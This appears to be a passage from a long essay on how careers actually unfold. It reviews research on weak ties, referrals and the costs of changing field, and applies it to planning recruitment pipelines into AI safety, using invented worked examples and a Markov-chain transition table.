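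The percentages represent only 9 and 15 people. The middle category is also very broad, covering both friends seen weekly and friends seen twice a year.

Donald Light raised a more serious objection, which Granovetter reported in a footnote. Most people have far more acquaintances than close friends, so most news should come from acquaintances even if each is less helpful. Suppose, for illustration, that a woman has 10 close friends, each with a 5% chance of telling her about a suitable job this year, and 200 acquaintances, each with a 1% chance. She can expect half a lead from her friends and two from her acquaintances. Four-fifths of her expected leads come from weak ties, although each friend is five times as likely as each acquaintance to provide one. Granovetter replied that nobody had the baseline figures, and that if news flowed in proportion to time spent together, close friends should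 provide much more of it than their number suggests.

Later surveys gave mixed results. Granovetter (1983), in *The Strength of Weak Ties: A Network Theory Revisited*, describes a study by Langlois of a branch of the Quebec provincial government, where 42.7% of 2,553 employees had found their jobs through personal contacts. The pattern depended heavily on occupation:

| Group | Weak ties | Strong ties |
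|---|---|---|
| Granovetter's Boston job changers | 27.8% | 16.7% |
| Quebec managers and administrators | 35.5% | 15.8% |
| Quebec professionals | 30.8% | 51.0% |
| Quebec office workers | 25.8% | 44.4% |

Granovetter admitted that his theory didn't explain why the Quebec professionals relied so much on strong ties.

Two American studies in the same review suggest that weak ties help only some people. Ericksen and Yancey found in Philadelphia that poorly educated workers who used weak ties earned less than otherwise similar people, whereas well-educated workers who used them earned more. Lin, Ensel and Vaughn found in upstate New York that weak ties were associated with better jobs only when they led to someone in a good position. Granovetter argues that an acquaintance helps by connecting a person to a different circle, and that poorer people's acquaintances are often friends of their relatives,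 so they know of the same openings.

### The LinkedIn experiments

Surveys can't settle whether weak ties cause people to get jobs, because sociable or able people may have both more acquaintances and better job prospects. In a commentary in *Science*, Wang and Uzzi (2022) wrote that no one had tested the theory causally until Rajkumar and colleagues traced more than 20 million LinkedIn users.

LinkedIn suggests new connections to its users through its "People You May Know" feature. Between 2015 and 2019, the company randomly assigned users to different versions of the feature's algorithm. Some versions led to more weak ties than others. This let the researchers isolate the extra ties that random assignment produced and test whether extra job moves followed. They excluded ties that people would have formed anyway, since those might have reflected ambition or talent.

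The 2015 experiment involved over 4 million users and created about 19 million connections. The 2019 experiments involved over 16 million users, about 2 billion new connections, 70 million job applications and 600,000 new jobs.

One measure of tie strength was the share of contacts that two people had in common:

strength = M / (D₁ + D₂ − M − 2)

Here M is the number of mutual connections, and D₁ and D₂ are the two people's totals. If one has 100 connections, the other has 60 and they share 10, the strength is 10/148, or about 0.07. The other measure was how often the two exchanged messages.

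The researchers counted a "job transmission" when a user joined a company where a connection had been working for at least a year, if the two had been connected for at least a year by then. In a simple correlation, stronger ties went with more job transmissions, but the experiment reversed this result. When the researchers measured tie strength by mutual connections, the chance of a transmission rose as a new contact shared more connections with the user, up to about ten, and then fell. When they measured it by messages, the least active ties helped most and the most active helped least. The chance that any one new tie led to a job was always well below 1%.

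A complete stranger is thus less useful than an acquaintance with a few mutual friends, which the simple version of Granovetter's theory doesn't predict. *Emergent Directedness in Social Contagion* (2025) offers an explanation based on complex contagion, in which people act only after several contacts have influenced them. On this account, someone with a few mutual friends could bring news from elsewhere, while those friends make it more persuasive. The paper's model produces the same inverted U in networks very unlike LinkedIn, but this shows only that the explanation is possible.

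The researchers also found that extra weak ties led to more applications than extra strong ties in industries that used a lot of software and information technology, or that suited remote work, while the reverse was true in industries that relied less on software. These results don't establish that weak ties matter especially in AI safety. The comparison counted applications because too little time had passed since 2019 to observe job moves, and the researchers' measure of "suitability for artificial intelligence" classified industries by the skills in their job postings and didn't pick out AI research.

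The evidence for the inverted U is also narrower than the headline numbers suggest. It comes from the 2015 experiment, and 98.8% of the 2015 data came from the United States. An analysis of whole networks instead of single ties also favoured medium-strength ties, but it wasn't precise enough to distinguish their effect from that of weak or strong ties. Users chose which suggestions to accept, and those who saw the suggestions were slightly younger and more active in looking for work than other members.

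The experiments could not show whether a contact had told anyone about a job. A user might have noticed where a new connection worked and applied on her own, or the connection might have recommended her. The main results also don't show whether the job paid well, suited her or lasted. Other evidence suggests that contacts don't reliably lead to better pay. When researchers compared offers made to the same students, those that came through contacts were worth 16% to 17% less than those from formal search. The students were still considerably more likely to accept offers that came through weak ties, because they saw more room to grow in those jobs. Among 8,000 Swiss graduates, those who had found work through contacts earned no more than others but tended to get jobs more closely related to their degrees.

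### Information and endorsement

A contact can tell someone about a job and can also recommend her to the employer. Telling her about the job takes a minute and requires no knowledge of her work, but recommending her puts the contact's own reputation at risk. In *Getting a Job*, a 1974 book on the same Boston survey, Granovetter reports that more than 80% of the contacts had also "put in a good word". He adds that people can't ask for this too often without straining the relationship.

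Strong ties have an advantage when help takes effort. Granovetter wrote in 1983 that close friends are more motivated to help and usually easier to reach. *Social Capital and Individual Performance* (2011) summarises research by Krackhardt, who argued that strong ties build trust, and by Hansen, who found that they help people pass on complex knowledge. A security engineer who wants to know what a research team does day to day may need several long conversations, and a friend is more likely to make time for them.

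In 1980s China, the state assigned most urban jobs, so news of a vacancy was of little use to people who couldn't apply for it. They needed an official willing to do them an unauthorised favour. Yanjie Bian (1997), in *Bringing Strong Ties Back In*, found that job seekers in Tianjin reached such officials mainly through strong ties, often using a go-between whom both sides trusted. Job markets in which employers advertise and candidates apply are very different, but the case shows that the best kind of tie depends on whether job seekers lack information or influence.

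Weak ties can endorse a candidate as well as tell her about a job. Most of the contacts in Granovetter's study were not close friends, but the great majority still put in a good word. A credible endorsement depends on having seen the candidate's work, which the usual measures of tie strength don't record. A manager who supervised someone for four years and now rarely sees her is a weak tie by frequency of contact, yet can describe her work better than most of her friends can, while a close friend from a choir may have nothing to tell an employer.

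This matters for experienced people entering AI safety. A bank's security engineer may have a dozen former colleagues who would vouch for her, but nobody in the field has heard of them. One new acquaintance could tell her about the vacancy at Hal's organisation but couldn't say whether she was good at her job.

### Whom referrals leave out

Employers like referrals because an employee who recommends someone knows both the person and the job. In *Do informal referrals lead to better matches?*, Brown, Setren and Topa checked whether this helps, using one large American company's records. Referred candidates were more likely to be hired, started on higher pay and stayed longer, though their pay advantage faded over time. Longer stays suggest better matches, but people may also stay because they have a friend at work.

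Employees at the company tended to refer people of their own sex, ethnicity, age and level of education. Suppose, in an invented example, that half of the people qualified for a job went to a few famous universities, but 80% of an organisation's staff did, and that staff refer someone of their own background 80% of the time. Then 68% of the people referred (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) will have gone to the famous universities, compared with 50% of the qualified people, even if no one rejects an outsider. Because 68% is lower than the existing 80%, repeated hiring would slowly reduce the imbalance, but only if staff from other backgrounds refer as many people as everyone else does.

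Unlike company records, an experiment in Malawi could show which qualified people might have been referred for a job but weren't. Beaman, Keleher and Magruder (2018), in *Do Job Networks Disadvantage Women?*, recruited survey interviewers and asked applicants to refer someone they knew. They randomly assigned applicants to refer a man, a woman, or a person of either sex. They also varied whether the payment for a referral depended on how well the referred person did on a skills test.

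Men who could choose whom to refer referred few women, although men who had to refer a woman found qualified ones. Paying for good performance didn't change this. Women referred more women, but not enough highly qualified ones to make up for the men's choices. The employer would have missed capable women whom its applicants already knew. The test measured skills before hiring, so the experiment provides less evidence than the American company's records about how referred people perform once hired. The size of the effect may also differ elsewhere, and a preference for one's own sex may not carry over to universities or professions.

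The same pattern is a concern for AI safety, a small field that already relies on familiar signals. If most AI safety researchers met through the same few programmes, they will mostly refer people from those programmes and share much of their news about jobs with them.

### Which parts of chance an organisation can influence

An organisation has most control over who can find out about a job. If it advertises a post publicly, people can hear about it without knowing Eva. Applicants with an endorsement still have an advantage, but the organisation can reduce it by giving every applicant the same work test, or by taking references from outside the field as seriously as those from inside. The Malawi experiment suggests that the organisation could also ask staff to refer a particular kind of candidate, such as someone who has never attended an AI safety programme.

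Event organisers can also influence who meets whom. Granovetter thought that maintaining weak ties might be the most important result of professional conferences. By Burt's reasoning, an event that introduces bank security staff to AI safety researchers should bring more new information than another dinner for researchers who already know each other. The LinkedIn results suggest inviting people who have a few contacts in common. Organisers can test such choices by arranging meetings at random.

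Staying in touch with a contact can make the timing of a vacancy matter less. If a team advertises one post a year and keeps it open for two months, a job seeker who talks to a contact once, at a random time, has a one in six chance of doing so while the post is open. If the two stay in touch for a year, the post will open during that time, and the job seeker has a one in two chance of hearing about it even if the contact remembers to mention it only half the time.

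Organisers can't control other parts of chance. They can seat two people together but can't make them like each other, and they can't tell which of two hundred introductions will matter in five years. Creating a bridge also doesn't guarantee that job news will cross it, because people may not want to share it. Ana, for example, may still decide to apply for the job herself.

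## What people gain and lose when they change field

If Ana takes the job at Hal's organisation, she will bring her security skills but leave behind her reputation at the bank and her knowledge of its systems. Questionnaires on boundaryless careers measure whether people like the idea of moving, not whether such an exchange is worthwhile. The evidence on whether moving is worthwhile looks contradictory. Managers who move sideways win more promotions, and artists and scientists tend to try several styles or topics before their best work. Yet star analysts do worse after changing firms, and scientists' papers have less impact the further they depart from the scientists' earlier work. Much of this conflict comes from treating different kinds of move as the same.

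### Four kinds of move

Ana could change her work in at least four ways, and each would cost her something different.

| Move | Example | What mostly carries over | What she loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| New role, same employer | She stops testing the bank's systems and runs its emergency response team | Her reputation, her colleagues and her knowledge of the bank | Practice at her old tasks |
| New employer, same work | She tests systems at another bank | Her skills and her standing in the profession | Her team, and her knowledge of how the old bank works |
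| New topic, same discipline | She turns from payment fraud to protecting AI models from theft | Her methods, her qualifications and many of her contacts | Detailed knowledge of the old topic, and her standing among its specialists |
| New field | She researches how to keep AI systems under human control | General skills, such as looking for weak points | Much of her background knowledge, and an audience that can judge her record |

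Real moves often combine these changes. Ana would change employer and topic together, and if she went on to do research, she would also change field.

In *How general is human capital?*, the economists Gathmann and Schönberg offer a reason why people lose more from some career moves than from others. They treat an occupation as a set of tasks and assume that people get better at the tasks they practise, so their skills carry over to other occupations with similar tasks. They found that skills were more portable than earlier research had suggested, and that skill at particular tasks accounted for up to 52% of the growth in people's wages. People mostly moved to occupations with similar tasks, and did so even more as they gained experience. That would make sense if experienced people have more to lose, but it also means there is less evidence about experienced people who move to very different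 work.

### Sideways within a firm

The most encouraging evidence concerns lateral moves within a firm. Jin and Waldman (2020) argue in *Lateral Moves, Promotions, and Task-Specific Human Capital* that such a move hurts the firm at first, because the manager is worse at the new job than at the old one. But senior posts draw on several kinds of skill, and a chief operating officer who has run both marketing and logistics can supervise both better. A firm should therefore accept the short-term loss only for managers it expects to promote.

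Jin and Waldman tested this in the 2017 working version of their paper, using records of 5,676 senior managers at 160 large American companies from 1981 to 1985. Of those who moved sideways in 1982, an average of 14.4% were promoted each year over the next three years, compared with 11.7% of those who didn't. After adjusting for pay, age, education and other differences, the movers were about 7 percentage points more likely to be promoted at least once in that time. Their total pay grew more slowly than other executives' in the first year and faster in the second and third, which fits the idea that a sideways move sets people back at first. Executives who moved in 1984 did slightly worse the following year than those who stayed, possibly because a reorganisation had hidden some promotions.

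Firms had a large say in who moved in these data. If they rotated their most promising managers, those managers would have risen anyway, and adjusting for past pay only partly removes this bias. The sample also includes only executives who appear in all five years, so it omits anyone who moved sideways, did badly and left in 1984. If failed moves often ended in departure, the figures make moving look safer than it was.

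In *Stepping Sideways to Step up*, Bidwell and Keller (2025) used eight years of records from a large American healthcare company to compare each person who moved laterally with colleagues who did not move that year but had similar roles, performance ratings and time in the job. The movers' chances of promotion rose, but only after three or four years, and the gain came from people who had switched to substantially different work. Their pay also grew faster, even without a promotion. Their performance did not improve, so a better fit between person and job probably doesn't explain the gain.

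In Jin and Waldman's model, firms move their future leaders sideways. At the healthcare company, the people who moved sideways had lower performance ratings and had spent longer in their jobs than those who were promoted. Since sideways moves preceded promotion in both settings, talent alone is unlikely to explain the pattern. Ambition might explain it, because someone who applies for a sideways job may also apply for more promotions, and matching people on their ratings doesn't remove that difference.

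Varied experience can also hurt a career, even with one employer. Ferguson and Hasan, cited by Bidwell and Keller, found that civil servants who had rotated through more specialisms waited longer for promotion. Highly educated people may also give up more when they leave the work they trained for. Jin and Waldman offer this explanation for their finding that 16.1% of executives with 17 years of schooling moved sideways, but only 8.1% of those with 19 years did.

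### Stars who change employers

All of those movers stayed with an employer who already knew them. Wall Street security analysts, who research companies for investors, show what happens when people do the same work at a new firm. The magazine *Institutional Investor* names the best analysts every year. According to IESE's *Entrepreneurial moves of top analysts* (2008), a place on the list can bring hundreds of thousands of dollars in extra pay and almost guarantees calls from headhunters.

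Groysberg, Lee and Nanda (2008) followed star analysts over nine years in *Can They Take It With Them?*. Those who switched employers performed worse on average, immediately and for at least five years. The decline was worst for analysts who joined weaker firms or moved without their teammates. Those who moved between equally capable firms did worse for only two years, and those who joined a better firm or took colleagues along showed no significant decline. Much of what looked like individual talent therefore seems to have depended on the team and the firm's resources.

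Some of the fall may have had nothing to do with moving. An analyst's best year is usually partly luck, so if a firm hires her right after it, her performance will probably fall, as it probably would have if she had stayed. But luck alone doesn't explain why analysts who brought colleagues kept up their performance. The choice of firm could matter too, since the best firms can pick the analysts with the best prospects. The length of the decline is also uncertain. Groysberg, Nanda and Nohria report in *Harvard Business Review* that 36% of analysts left the bank that had hired them within three years and another 29% in the two years after that, so a five-year decline may include the effects of another move.

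Stars' performance after a move also depended on why the new firm hired them. *Hiring Stars and Their Colleagues* (Groysberg and Lee, 2009) compared stars hired to strengthen an existing activity with those hired to start a new one. The first group's performance dipped briefly, while the second group's also suffered in the long run, though moving with colleagues preserved some of it. A small AI safety organisation that hires its first security specialist to build a programme from nothing is giving her the second, harder kind of job.

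### The pivot penalty

Scientists can change topic without changing employer, and their publications record each move. In *The pivot penalty in research*, Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025) measured how far millions of papers departed from their authors' previous work. They call this departure a pivot and calculate its size from the journals each paper cites.

A simplified example shows the calculation. Suppose a statistician's earlier papers cite three journals in the proportions 3, 4 and 0, and her new paper cites them in the proportions 3, 0 and 4. Treating the proportions as vectors, each of length 5, gives

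similarity = (3×3 + 4×0 + 0×4) / (5×5) = 0.36

and the size of the pivot is 1 − 0.36 = 0.64. A paper that cites the same mix of journals as before scores 0, and one that cites none of them scores 1.

Hill and colleagues counted a paper as high-impact if it was among the 5% most cited in its field and year. About 7% of the papers with the smallest pivots were high-impact, compared with about 2% of those with the largest. Patents with larger pivots also tended to have less impact, and this penalty has grown over several decades for both papers and patents.

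Scientists might pivot because their old work is going badly, in which case the penalty would partly reflect who pivots rather than pivoting itself. To test this, Hill and colleagues looked at events that gave scientists an outside reason to change direction. When covid-19 drew in researchers from many fields, those whose earlier work was furthest from the topic still tended to write less influential papers. This makes it less likely that failing scientists account for the whole penalty, though researchers still chose whether to work on covid.

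The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), a public review of an earlier version, praises the data but raises several concerns. The benefits of pivoting may arrive too late to appear in the citations that researchers count. Journals' preferences change. Journals are also an imperfect guide to fields, since someone who presents familiar work to new readers may cite different journals and appear to have changed field. Citations measure other researchers' attention, so a paper that was very useful to a field of fifty people could still count as low-impact.

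*The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) found that scientists already face a penalty when they apply to doctoral programmes in a new discipline. Having a recommendation from someone who had published in that discipline was associated with a penalty about three-quarters smaller. To use invented numbers, if a programme admits 12% of applicants from its own discipline and 8% of those from other disciplines, it would admit about 11% of the outsiders who have such a letter. This is only suggestive evidence that the letter itself helps, because applicants who can get one may be better prepared.

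Students who enrolled after changing discipline were less likely to graduate and no more likely to produce exceptional work. Their records don't support the common defence of risky moves, that a few succeed spectacularly.

### Exploration before a hot streak

A hot streak is a period in which someone produces several high-impact works close together. In *Understanding the onset of hot streaks across artistic, cultural, and scientific careers*, Liu, Dehmamy and colleagues (2021) studied what 2,128 artists, 4,337 film directors and 20,040 scientists were working on before and during such periods. They measured impact by auction prices, audience ratings and citations over ten years.

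To measure variety, they sorted each person's works into styles or topics and calculated

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + pₘ log pₘ) / log n

where p₁ to pₘ are the shares of work on each of m topics and n is the number of works. Eight papers divided equally among four topics give H = 0.67, while seven papers on one topic and one on another give 0.18. The chemist John Fenn scored 0.55 before his hot streak, when he worked on many different subjects. During it he concentrated on electrospray ionisation, scored 0.25, and later shared a Nobel Prize for that work.

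Liu and colleagues compared the real careers with versions in which the streak started on a random date. People's work was more varied than expected before a streak and more focused than expected during one. When people switched from exploration to focus, the chance that a streak would begin was 20.5% higher for artists, 13.8% higher for directors and 19.2% higher for scientists. These are relative increases, so for artists a chance of 10% would become about 12%. The chance was lower than usual when people explored without focusing afterwards or focused without exploring first.

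The topic the scientists settled on was less likely to be the most recent, most cited or most popular of those they had tried. They also tended to explore in small teams and then work in larger ones.

Success may have caused some of the specialisation, so the evidence doesn't clearly support advising everyone to explore and then specialise. A chemist whose paper does well can get grants and students for more of the same, and a director whose film makes money can make the sequel. Liu and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational and the effect as modest. They also needed people with long careers and many works, so their data probably leave out anyone who explored, found nothing and gave up early.

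### How all of this can be true

Liu and colleagues measure exploration by how evenly someone's work is spread over topics. Those topics can be closely related, so a person can explore without making a large pivot. A chemist who tries five kinds of ionisation explores a great deal within her expertise, while writing a single paper on labour law would be a huge pivot for her. Both sets of findings are compatible with the advice to try several things near what one already knows.

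The studies also cover different stretches of time. A pivot score compares a paper with its author's previous work, so it is high for her first paper on a new subject and much lower for her tenth. The penalty on the early papers is a loss from entering the field, and it doesn't show whether her later work there makes up for it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher who stays in her field produces work worth 10 units a year. If she moves, she produces 4, 7 and 10 units in the first three years and 12 a year after that. She is 9 units behind after three years, then gains 2 a year and catches up in the middle of the eighth year. If her output settles at 10 instead of 12, she never catches up. If she changes field every three years, she produces 21 units in each cycle instead of 30. The result depends heavily on whether moving eventually makes people better than they would have been,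 and the doctoral students' records give reason to doubt that it usually does.

Staying in a field also has disadvantages, which the example leaves out because it assumes that the old field doesn't change. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) looked at the years when deep learning displaced older methods and found that scientists who kept closest to their own previous work lost impact. Part of the loss came from declining interest in their topics. Anyone who went on studying kernel methods, an older technique, would have attracted fewer citations for this reason. But the popularity of topics explained only about a fifth of the penalty. When a discipline is changing quickly, moving to its new topics may be safer than continuing with old ones, though that is a much smaller change than entering a different field.

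People's reasons for moving probably explain some of the remaining disagreement. Managers often move sideways because someone thinks they have potential, which makes moving look beneficial. It looks harmful when scientists change subject because a grant ended or a line of work failed, as sometimes happens. None of these studies assigned people to move at random, so their figures for people who moved are a poor guide to what would happen if everyone else did.

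### A pipeline or a braided river?

Moves between fields also test the pipeline image of science careers. UNT Libraries (2014), summarising work by Cannady, Greenwald and Harris, notes that American education policy had relied on this image since the 1990s, with minimal gains in the number of STEM professionals, especially among women and minorities. These small gains don't prove the image was at fault, since the programmes could have failed for other reasons.

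Cannady, Greenwald and Harris compared the pipeline image with actual careers, using a national study that began with American eighth-graders in 1988. More than half of those who became scientists or engineers roughly followed the pipeline, but nearly half did not. The Heldrich Center reported a much smaller share of late entrants among STEM graduates, about one in five. The two figures needn't conflict, because a study that begins at school covers more years in which someone can be off the expected route.

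People who stay in a field may also change direction. A *Science Advances* study, listed with *Pipeline Schmipeline* in the US National Science Foundation's repository, examined 921 students who stayed in biomedical fields until they graduated and still planned biomedical careers. Almost half had changed their career plans, nearly twice the number of students who had left biomedicine altogether, so counting only those who left would miss most of the changes.

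In Eos (2021), a magazine about Earth and space science, Batchelor and colleagues proposed a braided river as an alternative to the pipeline image. A braided river has many channels that split, shift and rejoin. People can enter it at different points, change channel, or leave and come back. Slides from Northwestern University also object that the pipeline treats the traditional academic path as the proper one and excludes the rest.

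An image is more useful if it leads people to expect something different, and this one does:

| Question | Pipeline | Braided river |
|---|---|---|
| Where do a field's new workers come from? | The stage before | The stage before, neighbouring fields, and people who once left |
| What happens to those who leave? | The field loses them | Some return, perhaps with new skills |
| What happens if an early course closes? | Later stages shrink in proportion | Later stages shrink less, because people arrive by other channels |

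The last row is the best test, because a university that cuts its introductory places by a third can count its graduates four years later. The students who came to STEM from other subjects are some evidence for the river model. There is less evidence about people who leave a field and later return. The biomedical study, for example, concentrated on students who had stayed, so it can't show how many leavers come back.

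The river metaphor also has weaknesses. Without an estimate of how many people use each channel, it fits almost any career. It also makes changing field look effortless, like water running from one channel to another, whereas the pivot penalty suggests that people lose something when they move, and lose more the further they go.

### When a new field is worth the cost

Changing field is most likely to be worthwhile when the daily tasks stay similar even though the subject changes. A security engineer who takes a job protecting an AI organisation's computers can use most of what she knows in the first week. If she instead joins a team that studies the mathematics of machine learning, she will be a beginner who expects a senior salary. Many experienced people entering AI safety face this kind of choice.

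Newcomers also benefit when somebody in the new field can judge their work and vouch for it, as the doctoral applicants' letters suggest. The analysts' records suggest that joining a capable organisation or moving with a colleague helps too. Someone who must move alone is probably wise to strengthen existing work before starting something new.

A person loses less by leaving a field when the work there is running out, and more when she is in the middle of her best years. She also needs enough time and money to get through the early dip and then concentrate on one thing. In the invented example, a researcher who retired after seven years would have done better to stay.

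These studies measure success by promotions, pay, rankings or citations, but many people who move to AI safety want something else. If Ana's work would matter three times as much at Hal's organisation, she could be half as productive there and still achieve one and a half times as much as she does now. But the factor of three is her own estimate, and she can't use these studies to check it.

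## Whether unpredictable careers make funnel planning fail

Ana can't know how her move will turn out, and neither can an organisation that hopes to recruit more people like her. It is tempting to conclude that nobody should plan by stages at all. The argument goes like this:

1. Nobody can predict individual careers.
2. Planning by stages works only if somebody can predict individual careers.
3. So planning by stages doesn't work.

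The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it must dispute one of them. The first premise is too strong as stated, because most people who are nurses today will still be nurses next year. A weaker version is easier to defend and is enough for the argument. If 200 people have just taken a course on AI safety, nobody can say which of them will work in the field five years from now.

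The second premise is the weak one, because whether it holds depends on what somebody is planning. A career adviser helping one lawyer needs to know about that lawyer, but a funder choosing between 50 and 100 programme places needs to know roughly how many people will find jobs afterwards, because the budget doesn't depend on which people do.

### The hires a funnel leaves out

In the invented talent funnel, 200 people took a course, 50 entered a mentored programme, and 20 of those got jobs. The calculation left out the other 150 people who took the course. Suppose each of them has a 3% chance a year, also an invented figure, of getting an AI safety job some other way, such as through a former colleague or an advertisement.

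The chance that one of them is still without such a job after five years is 0.97⁵, or about 86%, which leaves a 14.1% chance of having got one. Among 150 people, that makes 150 × 0.141, or about 21 hires. If each person's luck is independent of everyone else's, the standard deviation is

√(150 × 0.141 × 0.859) ≈ 4.3

so the forecast is 21 hires, give or take 4. The number would almost always fall between 13 and 30.

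A forecaster who had to make a separate prediction for each of the 150 people should predict that each will not be hired, since each has only a 14% chance. Together, those predictions amount to a forecast of no hires, which is too low if the true number is near 21. The group forecast is much better, even though it doesn't identify who will be hired.

A planner who counts hires when the programme ends will find 20 and miss the other 21. If the course and programme together cost £1 million, the cost per hire looks like £50,000 at that point but about £24,000 five years later. Neither figure shows what the course caused, because some or all of the 21 might have found their jobs without it. 80,000 Hours acknowledges a related problem with its estimate for BlueDot's courses. A fuller count would add alumni who take jobs later and subtract those who eventually leave the field.

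Real programmes leave out far more than 150 people. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* puts rejections per fellowship in the hundreds, and sometimes the thousands. MATS turned away or lost about 2,080 of its 2,203 applicants in summer 2026. At the invented rate, nearly 300 of them would have AI safety jobs within five years, more than twice the number of offers MATS made, but nobody has measured the real rate.

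Some rejected applicants also keep applying and get in. The student who wrote *My MATS 11.0 application experience* had failed to get into two other fellowships, and only one of the nine MATS research streams he applied to accepted him. A South African applicant says in *Thoughts on interviewing candidates for AI safety* that several fellowships rejected him before MATS accepted him.

The forecast has a smaller percentage error for larger groups. With 15,000 people instead of 150, it would be about 2,120 hires, give or take 43, an error of 2%. With 15 people, it would be two hires, give or take 1.4, with a one in ten chance of none at all. So if people's luck is independent, unpredictable careers are a serious problem for the organiser of a small student group but a minor one for a large funder.

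### When one event hits everyone

People's career outcomes often aren't independent. If a major funder cuts its budget, all 150 people will find it harder to get a job in the same year.

Suppose that funding over the next five years is equally likely to be good or bad. Each person has a 5% chance a year of getting a job if funding is good and a 1% chance if it is bad, so the average is still 3%.

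| Funding | Chance of a job within five years | Expected hires among 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Steady (3% a year) | 14.1% | 21 |
| Good (5% a year) | 22.6% | 34 |
| Bad (1% a year) | 4.9% | 7 |

The average of the good and bad cases is still about 21 hires, but the standard deviation is now about 14 instead of 4. The planner will probably see a number near 34 or 7, and hardly ever one near 21. Adding people doesn't make the gap proportionally smaller. With 15,000 course-takers, the result would be about 3,390 or 740 hires.

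For each of the 150 people, almost nothing has changed. Their chance of a job is 13.8%, compared with 14.1% before, and their careers are about as unpredictable as they were. The trouble comes from the correlation between them. When n people each have a chance p of success, and any two of their outcomes have a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of the total is

√(n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ])

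In the example, ρ is only 0.066, which a researcher comparing pairs of careers would easily overlook. But it more than triples the uncertainty because there are so many pairs. Referrals can have a similar effect on a smaller scale. If one course-taker gets a job by luck and recommends two classmates who are then hired, all three hires depend on the same chance event.

The argument that unpredictable careers make funnel planning fail is much harder to dismiss when it is about group rates. Planning by stages needs these rates to be stable, and in a small field with few funders, they may all change together. Even a forecast for a large population can fail, as the American forecast of a shortage of 675,000 science and engineering graduates did.

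AI safety looks vulnerable to shocks that hit everyone at once. Bergal (2026), in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, writes that her field-building team at Coefficient Giving gave away over $150 million in 2025. If this one funder changed its mind, many programmes could be affected. Commenters on her post expect large changes in both directions. One expects donations from people who have made money at the AI company Anthropic to bring much more funding soon. Another suspects that about half of the people who start working on AI safety in the next year will never catch up with AI systems' research ability, and would already put less effort into the early parts of the funnel.

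These are guesses, but a planner doesn't have to know which is right. She can work out what she would do with 7 hires and with 34, and avoid commitments that make sense only near 21, for example by renting space for one year instead of five. Replying to the worry about rapid AI progress, one commenter says that many people, including some university students, do useful work within a year of getting involved. If so, a plan for next year's places needs to forecast only one year ahead for those people, which leaves less time for a shock to make the forecast wrong.

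### A table in place of a funnel

The 21 missing hires don't require planners to give up conversion rates. They require more of them. A planner can replace the funnel with a table that gives the chance of moving from each situation to every other situation in a year. Mathematicians call this a Markov chain. All the rates here are invented:

| This year | Next year: other work | Next year: programme | Next year: AI safety job |
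|---|---|---|---|
| Other work | 92% | 5% | 3% |
| Programme | 45% | 15% | 40% |
| AI safety job | 10% | 2% | 88% |

Each row adds up to 100% because everyone must be in one of the listed states. Side entry is the 3% who go straight from other work to an AI safety job. Exit is the 10% who leave such a job for other work. People who have left can return by either route in the first row. The 15% in the second row go from one programme to another. A funnel is the same kind of table with most of these cells set to zero.

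To find next year's numbers, multiply the people in each row by the rates in that row and add up each column. Starting with 150 people in other work and 50 in the programme, the number with AI safety jobs after a year is 150 × 3% + 50 × 40% = 24.5. Repeating the calculation gives these results:

| | Other work | Programme | AI safety job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 150 | 50 | 0 |
| After 2 years | 157 | 11 | 32 |
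| After 3 years | 152 | 10 | 38 |
| After 5 years | 145 | 10 | 45 |

The count of 45 covers people currently working in the field, which is usually what an employer or funder cares about. It includes some who left and came back, and excludes others who once had a job in the field but have since left.

The table also lets a planner compare changes that a funnel can't represent:

| Change | AI safety jobs after 5 years |
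|---|---|
| None | 45 |
| Programme hiring rises from 40% to 50% a year | 51 |
| Departures for other work fall from 10% to 5% a year | 51 |
| Direct hiring from other work rises from 3% to 5% a year | 56 |

A planner who used only a funnel would see only the first of these improvements and might spend the whole budget on it. With these numbers, keeping people in their jobs would do as much good as placing more of them, and hiring directly would do more. Different rates would change this ranking, and the costs could easily reverse it.

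The calculation also has a weakness, because it assumes that what people do next depends only on where they are now. Someone who spent four years in AI safety and left for a bank is in the same row as a banker who has taken one course, although she would probably find it much easier to return. The planner can give her a separate row, but going from three situations to four increases the number of rates required from six to twelve, since the last rate in each row follows from the others.

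### What data the table needs

Filling in the table requires following the same people every year, including those who left or whom programmes rejected. Each person must also be in exactly one row at a time. MATS lets applicants choose several research tracks, so adding the track funnels together would double-count anyone who chose two.

Small groups give unreliable rates. If 150 people each have a 3% chance of being hired directly each year, the planner will see four or five moves a year, give or take two, and could easily estimate the rate at 1.6% or 4.4%. Following the group for longer gives the planner more moves to count and shows whether the rates rise and fall together. One year's data can't show the effect of a shock that comes later.

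Short follow-ups will miss people who take years to get a job. The *MATS Spring 2024 extension retrospective* drew partly on a survey and interviews with 18 scholars about five months after their programme. That is a sensible time to ask whether the programme led straight to a job, but too early to learn who will get one in the fourth year.

Non-response is a bigger problem. In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes. Richards reports that 72 alumni (46%) responded, and that 78% of these were working on AI alignment or control, either in a job or independently. That is about 56 of roughly 157 alumni. The true share would be 36% if no non-respondents were doing such work and 90% if all of them were. Both extremes are unlikely, but the range can't be narrowed from the survey alone.

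Estimates of rare moves are even more sensitive to who replies. Only one respondent (1.4%) reported working on AI capabilities, meaning making AI systems more powerful. The *MATS alumni impact analysis* adds that two more alumni who had gone into such work replied too late for the statistics, and including them would have tripled the count. Moves into capabilities work matter more than most because some critics worry that safety programmes supply staff to the companies creating the risk.

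Researchers can use public profiles without needing anyone to reply, but the profiles have gaps too. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* uses LinkedIn to trace more than 600 alumni of several fellowships and the links between programmes. It includes only people who listed their fellowship, and people are less likely to list less competitive ones. A table built from these profiles would therefore undercount moves out of the early programmes. Deciding which employers counted as AI safety also took judgement, and another researcher might classify them differently.

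In an analysis of its own selection process, MATS recommends tracking returning applicants by the round they first applied in and how far they got. If people do better on a second attempt, they may have improved, or the weaker applicants may just have given up. Programmes already hold most of the records needed to distinguish these explanations, so the tracking would take very little extra work. If several programmes pooled their records, they could also follow people whom one rejected and another accepted.

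### Two critics within effective altruism

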